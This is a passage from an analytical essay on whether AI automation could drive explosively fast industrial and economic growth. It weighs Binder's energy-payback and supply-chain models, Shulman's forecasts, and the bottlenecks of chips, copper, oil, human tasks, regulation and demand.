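Binder uses a more direct method in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* (2026). He designs a solar power system that needs as little energy to build as possible, using known physical methods but allowing for decades of engineering progress. Its panels are plastic films weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which robots would unroll on the ground and staple down. Each film contains two thin layers of perovskite, a crystal that absorbs light well. Power for the night comes from batteries that turn iron into rust and back, and aluminium cables carry the system's electricity to factories.

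The equipment lasts one year instead of the usual 25, which saves a lot of material. Including batteries and 1,000 kilometres of cable, the system takes 10.4 days to generate the energy used to build it. If energy were the only limit, it could double in about a week.

But the factories take energy too, and as with robots, faster growth raises their share of the cost. If the system grows at a rate g per day, Binder's figures give a payback time of 10.4 + 154g days. The highest possible growth rate is one divided by the payback time, so:

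154g² + 10.4g = 1, which gives g ≈ 0.054 per day, or a doubling in 13 days.

Delays in making materials and building factories lengthen this to 16 days. Binder's four designs range from 9 to 23 days and stay at about a month or less even if every step in the supply chain adds 12 days of transport.

On these figures, Shulman's suggestion that energy could eventually double in a month is physically plausible. But the design exists only on paper. Nobody has deployed its type of panel at scale, tests of one battery catalyst have lasted only hundreds of hours, and the estimate of how much equipment the factories would need came from the AI model Claude.

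Cheap energy would not make the rest of the economy double in weeks, either. In Binder's model of existing production methods, making energy free raises the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, which cuts the doubling time from about seven months to five and a half, because machine tools and steel become the next limit. Binder thinks mining and smelting could speed up enough to keep pace, but vehicles, robots and chips might not, since they need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing. This is essentially Wiblin's objection, and nobody has yet answered it for doubling times of weeks.

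Binder also does not think that fast-growing algae offer a way around the speed limit. Algae cannot generate electricity, hold a large structure together or move energy over long distances.

### The limit set by sunlight and waste heat

Energy would eventually limit even the fastest growth on Earth. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that people use about 10^13 watts, while 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Capturing 5 to 10% of that sunlight would provide 1 to 2 × 10^16 watts, or 1,000 to 2,000 times present use. Energy use would reach that level after ten or eleven doublings. This would take about a decade at one doubling a year, about five years at one every six months, and less than six months at Binder's doubling time of 16 days.

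By then there would be over a million watts for every person alive today. Shulman calculated that this could power 10,000 human-sized robots per person, or 50,000 AI minds if each used as little energy as a human brain.

Getting that much energy from sunlight would be harder than it looks from the percentages. If Binder's panels covered all the land on Earth, they would supply about 6 × 10^15 watts, which is below Shulman's range. Reaching that range would require more efficient panels or platforms at sea, both of which Shulman discussed.

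Materials could run short sooner. Binder's design would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium at about 10^14 watts, though seawater contains more iodine and other designs might avoid caesium. His table implies that panels would exhaust known copper resources before they covered a third of the land, although he writes that copper becomes a limit only once they cover most of it.

Heat also limits growth. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth has to radiate into space. Solar panels add relatively little heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway, but all the heat from nuclear reactors is extra. If reactors supplied 10^16 watts, the extra heat would average about 20 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, roughly five times the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Keeping it to one watt per square metre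 would limit nuclear power to about 5 × 10^14 watts, fewer than six doublings above today's total energy use.

Shulman expected this limit to push industries that use a lot of energy, such as computing, into space. He estimated that the rest of the solar system has about two billion times as much solar energy and capacity to shed heat as Earth, enough for another 31 doublings.

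## What could slow the expansion

Sunlight and waste heat limit growth on Earth to about ten doublings, but growth could slow long before then. Some objections apply only to Shulman's doubling times of months, while others apply to any claim that AI will cause explosive growth. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines explosive growth as world output rising by at least 30% a year. At that rate output doubles in a little over two and a half years, so explosive growth could still happen even if Shulman is badly wrong about the speed.

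### Too few machine tools

The most direct problem for Shulman's timetable is that today's factories make plenty of consumer goods but few of the machines and metals that go into new factories. Binder modelled how the American economy could move from its present mix of industries to the mix that would grow fastest. He assumed that robots can replace every worker from the start and that people keep consuming as much as they do today.

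In this model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months because so little of the economy makes them now. Electricity and other utilities take the longest to double, since they are already a large industry and need much equipment to expand. Binder treats them as the best single measure of the economy's size because everything else needs energy.

| Assumptions | Energy output doubles after | Energy output quadruples after |
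|---|---|---|
| Plants keep their present hours | 4.3 years | 6.2 years |
| Plants run around the clock | 2.4 years | 3.8 years |
| Around the clock, with six-month building delays and half of output invested | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
| Around the clock, with one-year delays and 30% of output invested | 6.7 years | over 10 years |

Investing more than about 70% of output doesn't help, because the industries that make machinery cannot expand any faster. Reusing existing buildings and equipment also helps surprisingly little. America has about $50 trillion of them, and Binder's model allowed any of them to be dismantled for parts, but this saved a few months at most, even when he assumed that builders could recover an unrealistically large share. Most of the equipment is already used to make things people need, and much of the remaining stock is housing. Converting car plants could speed up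 early robot production, but it would not provide the power stations and steelworks that a larger economy needs.

In Binder's model, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches the hundreds of millions by the eighth. If each does the work of four people, 20 million robots replace 80 million workers, about half the American labour force. Shulman had expected robots to overtake people at physical work in less than a year.

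Much of the gap comes from what each assumes about existing factories. Shulman assumes that AI has already made workers several times as productive and redesigned the robots and production lines. Binder allows no new methods. He only lets factories run for longer, which alone cuts the first doubling from 4.3 years to 2.4. Better management would presumably cut it further, so his figures are not a lower limit. But he also optimistically assumes that fully capable robots are available at the start, and six-month building delays raise the 2.4 years to about four. The number of robots could double in months early on because they are such a small part of the economy, but a first doubling of the whole economy in under a year looks unachievable.

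### Chip factories

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin asked Shulman whether chip factories, which take years to build, would slow the expansion. Shulman answered that chip companies expand slowly largely because expansion is risky. TSMC has survived several busts that put competitors out of business after they had built too much. In 2023 it said that AI chips made up 6% of its revenue and that it expected the share to reach the teens within five years, a forecast Shulman thought too low. He argued that TSMC and ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, could both expand much faster if they were sure of having customers. He also saw a shortage of trained staff as a big obstacle, but thought AI could fix it by guiding untrained workers.

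Shulman pointed to companies such as Tesla and Amazon as evidence that complicated manufacturing can grow quickly. They grew by 30% or even 50% a year while building factories and warehouses, which means doubling every 1.7 to 2.6 years. Wiblin objected that such companies take trained people and supplies from the rest of the economy, which an entire economy cannot do. Shulman replied that Tesla had become too large a share of world battery demand to rely on diverting supplies from others. Even so, the example supports doubling in about two years rather than months.

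A reader of Binder's first estimates expected advanced chips to be the main bottleneck, perhaps after several doublings, because extra money may not speed up such a complex industry with such long lead times. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that the industry can make up for long lead times by building more capacity. He added that he had not investigated the question in detail, and that his tables might not show a chip shortage because they group chips into a larger sector.

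By a rough calculation from Shulman's own figures, chip supply would not delay the first doubling. His central estimate is that a server with eight advanced chips can do the work of about 130 people, so the robots of year four would need around five million chips. His round figure for new chips in 2024 was 10 million a year. But the calculation depends on how much computing a human brain does, and plausible estimates of that span four orders of magnitude. If each robot needed 100 times as much computing, the robots of year four would need 500 million chips, and chip factories could easily become the tightest limit.

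Shulman conceded that growth would be limited by any step that takes a fixed time however many machines work on it, as pregnancy does. A crystal might need a certain number of days to grow, or an experiment might need years to run. He had not found a good example of a step that would stop fast growth, and he thought parallel experiments and simulation could get around most such delays. That is plausible for a single slow step, but chips are a harder case because the factories, their machines and the parts for those machines all have their own lead times.

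### Copper and oil

Shortages of raw materials would affect any fast-growing industrial economy. The most important shortage would probably be copper. People have mined about 800 million tonnes of it, and nearly all of that is still in use, so doubling the economy's equipment would take roughly another 800 million. The ore is also getting poorer, falling from an average of about 2% copper in 1900 to about 0.5% today.

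Binder assumes that halving the copper content of ore doubles the mining equipment needed per tonne. An economy five times as large would mine ore with 0.25% copper and use twice as much equipment per tonne. An economy ten times as large would mine ore with 0.15% copper and use 3.3 times as much. Below about 0.1%, the copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

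An economy ten times the size of today's that used copper in the same way would need about 8 billion tonnes in total. Binder estimates total copper resources, including undiscovered deposits, at 5 to 6 billion tonnes, so industry would have to switch to aluminium well before the economy reached that size. Aluminium cables are thicker than copper ones but weigh half as much for the same current, while aluminium motors are about 1.3 times as large and heavy. The switch would be inconvenient but would not prevent expansion. Mining is only about 1% of output, and Binder finds that poorer metal ores would lower the growth rate from 0.79 a year to about 0.77.

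Oil would run short much sooner. The world has used about 1.6 trillion barrels, and producers could recover about 1.5 trillion more. Binder estimates that doubling the economy's equipment would take 0.7 to 1 trillion barrels. An economy five times as large would need 2.5 to 3.5 trillion, which is more than the recoverable supply. Gas and coal would last longer, but burning them on that scale would do enormous damage to the climate.

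The alternative is to run nearly everything on electricity. In Binder's model, a solar-powered economy takes 18 months to double, not counting construction delays. That may be optimistic, because the model includes only four hours of battery storage, and Binder agreed with a reader that this is not enough. Oil is therefore a reason to doubt doubling in months unless solar equipment improves a great deal, but only a weak reason to doubt explosive growth, because even doubling every two years means growing 41% a year.

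### Tasks that stay human

Economists' most common objection is the Baumol effect, in which sectors with slow productivity growth take a rising share of spending and so hold back the whole economy. Farming used to be most of the economy, but it became so productive that people now spend little on food, and further gains in farming barely affect total growth. Similarly, if AI makes most things nearly free, growth could depend on whatever AI cannot do.

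Shulman replied that many versions of this objection deny the premise that AI can do everything people can do. Critics say that someone will still have to handle marketing, management or entrepreneurship, but people do those jobs, so such an AI will do them too. He said that several capable economists had rejected explosive growth while implicitly assuming that AI would fail at many jobs, and that some changed their minds once they considered an AI that could do them all.

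Binder instead accepts that some tasks will still need people and asks how much that matters. Suppose production takes 20 tasks, with five workers on each. If robots take over 19 of them, all 100 workers can move to the last one. Production can then grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before the number of workers limits it. This assumes that everyone can learn the remaining task. If it takes a rare skill, the limit comes sooner.

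The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, make a more careful case for bottlenecks. They treat tasks as links in a chain, where output depends heavily on the weakest ones. The important quantity is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 0 production follows a fixed recipe, and at σ = 1 no task is essential. They use 0.5. If tasks that account for a share s of the economy become unlimited, output is multiplied by:

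(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited software would make the country only 2% richer. All paid mental work makes up about a third of the economy, and an unlimited amount of it would raise output by 50%.

These gains are small partly because the calculation holds everyone else's work fixed. Erdil and Besiroglu let workers and equipment move to the tasks that AI cannot do. If a fraction f of tasks stays human and everything else becomes unlimited, output rises by a factor of (1/f)^(1/(1 − σ)). Binder's 20-fold example is the harshest case, with σ equal to zero.

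| Share of tasks that stay human | Fixed recipe (σ = 0) | Tasks replace each other poorly (σ = 1/3) | Tasks replace each other fairly well (σ ≈ 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20× | 89× | about 36,000× |
| 10% | 10× | 32× | about 3,200× |
| 25% | 4× | 8× | 128× |

So even with bottlenecks, growth could be large if few tasks stay human, but it would be much smaller if a quarter do. An eightfold rise would have to happen within about eight years to average 30% a year. The table also assumes unlimited robots and computers for all the other tasks, and building those would take years.

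Jones and Tonetti's forecasts are much lower than Shulman's. In their main simulation, output is only 4% higher in 2040 than if growth had stayed on its old path, and 19% higher in 2060. Growth eventually explodes both in that simulation and in the one where machines take over every task, but the paths look almost the same for 75 years whether or not a few tasks stay human. The forecasts are low because automation in the simulations continues roughly as it has since 1950. If AI also makes research 25% more productive, output after 20 years is 22% above the old path instead of 4%.

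The historical record is shaky because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT what share of tasks machines had taken over in each period. In a March 2026 draft, they also lowered their estimate of how much faster machines improve than workers, from at least five percentage points a year to at least three, so the forecasts may change too. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) describes a faster scenario in which growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, and argues that growth will reach at least 30% because automation will come sooner than Jones assumes.

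The disagreement is mostly about when AI will be able to do nearly everything. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, writes that growth can accelerate only after the vast majority of weak links are gone. Shulman's argument starts at that point, so the forecasts are evidence that reaching it could take a long time, not that growth would be slow afterwards.

Weak links also matter less for factories than for GDP. People may still provide childcare and live music, and these may take up most of consumer spending, but a steelworks needs neither. Physical production could therefore double every year while GDP rose much more slowly. A human task within the industrial chain would hold production back. One plausible example is checking what AI has done, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of having people do this is the true bottleneck. Checking whether a gear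 fits is easy to automate, but approving a new reactor design may not be. Erdil and Besiroglu likewise warn that people may have to supervise AI systems they cannot trust, and they think this makes a figure as high as 25% less far-fetched.

### Regulation, adoption and demand

Governments could also forbid the expansion, as many have done with nuclear power. Shulman thought this comparison misleading, because a country that bans nuclear power pays slightly more for electricity, and a country that allows it cannot supply the rest of the world. But an automated economy could start in one permissive place, such as the United Arab Emirates, and grow until it outproduced everyone else. Its neighbours would see the incomes and weapons it produced. He considered nuclear weapons a better comparison, because every great power either built them or joined an alliance that had them.

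Binder's simplest model of the transition shows how little investment such a place would need. Suppose a country puts a fraction f of its output each year into an automated sector that reinvests everything and grows at a rate g. If the country has k years' worth of output in capital, its economy doubles after:

t = ln(1 + gk/f) / g

Binder finds that investing 13% of output doubles the economy in about five years, and investing 0.1% doubles it in about twelve. Cutting investment 130-fold therefore delays the doubling by only about seven years.

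In the model, the new sector can buy whatever it needs from outside. A small haven would have to import machine tools and advanced chips, however, and a few countries could refuse to sell them. History suggests that such controls are hard to enforce. Erdil and Besiroglu note that England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but people smuggled out machines and blueprints until it gave up in the 1840s. A chip factory is much harder to smuggle than a spinning machine, though, so controls might work better this time.

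Shulman did not expect growth to be as fast as possible. He hoped the great powers would agree to slow down, perhaps to one doubling a year instead of one a month, because a four-year election cycle would otherwise span the equivalent of the Industrial Revolution. His argument works well against a permanent ban by a few countries but is much weaker against an agreement among the great powers or a delay of several years.

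Slow adoption may cause such delays even without new laws. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on its capabilities. Shulman thought competition would force that change. Companies that let AI manage them would outgrow the rest, and where the law required a human decision, an executive would sign whatever the AI had prepared. New companies could also build automated factories without reforming old ones, though they would still need land, permits, insurance and connections to the power grid. Binder considers a few years of diffusion negligible compared with the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. This is reasonable when asking whether an industrial explosion will happen at all, but a delay of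 a few years would overturn Shulman's timetable.

Insufficient demand is a weaker objection, raised by a reader who asked Binder who would buy a car every other day. Most output in a fast-growing economy is machinery that other factories buy, and people's wants are far from satisfied. Binder calculates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings. Growth beyond that would need another purpose, such as military competition or expansion into space.

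Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to explosive growth and rate each as unlikely or very unlikely to prevent it. They still put the chance of explosive growth this century at only about even, if AGI arrives by then. Several unlikely obstacles can add up to a large risk, and the economic models that predict explosive growth have never been tested under such conditions. They consider high confidence unwarranted, but they also think it unreasonable to put the chance below 20%.
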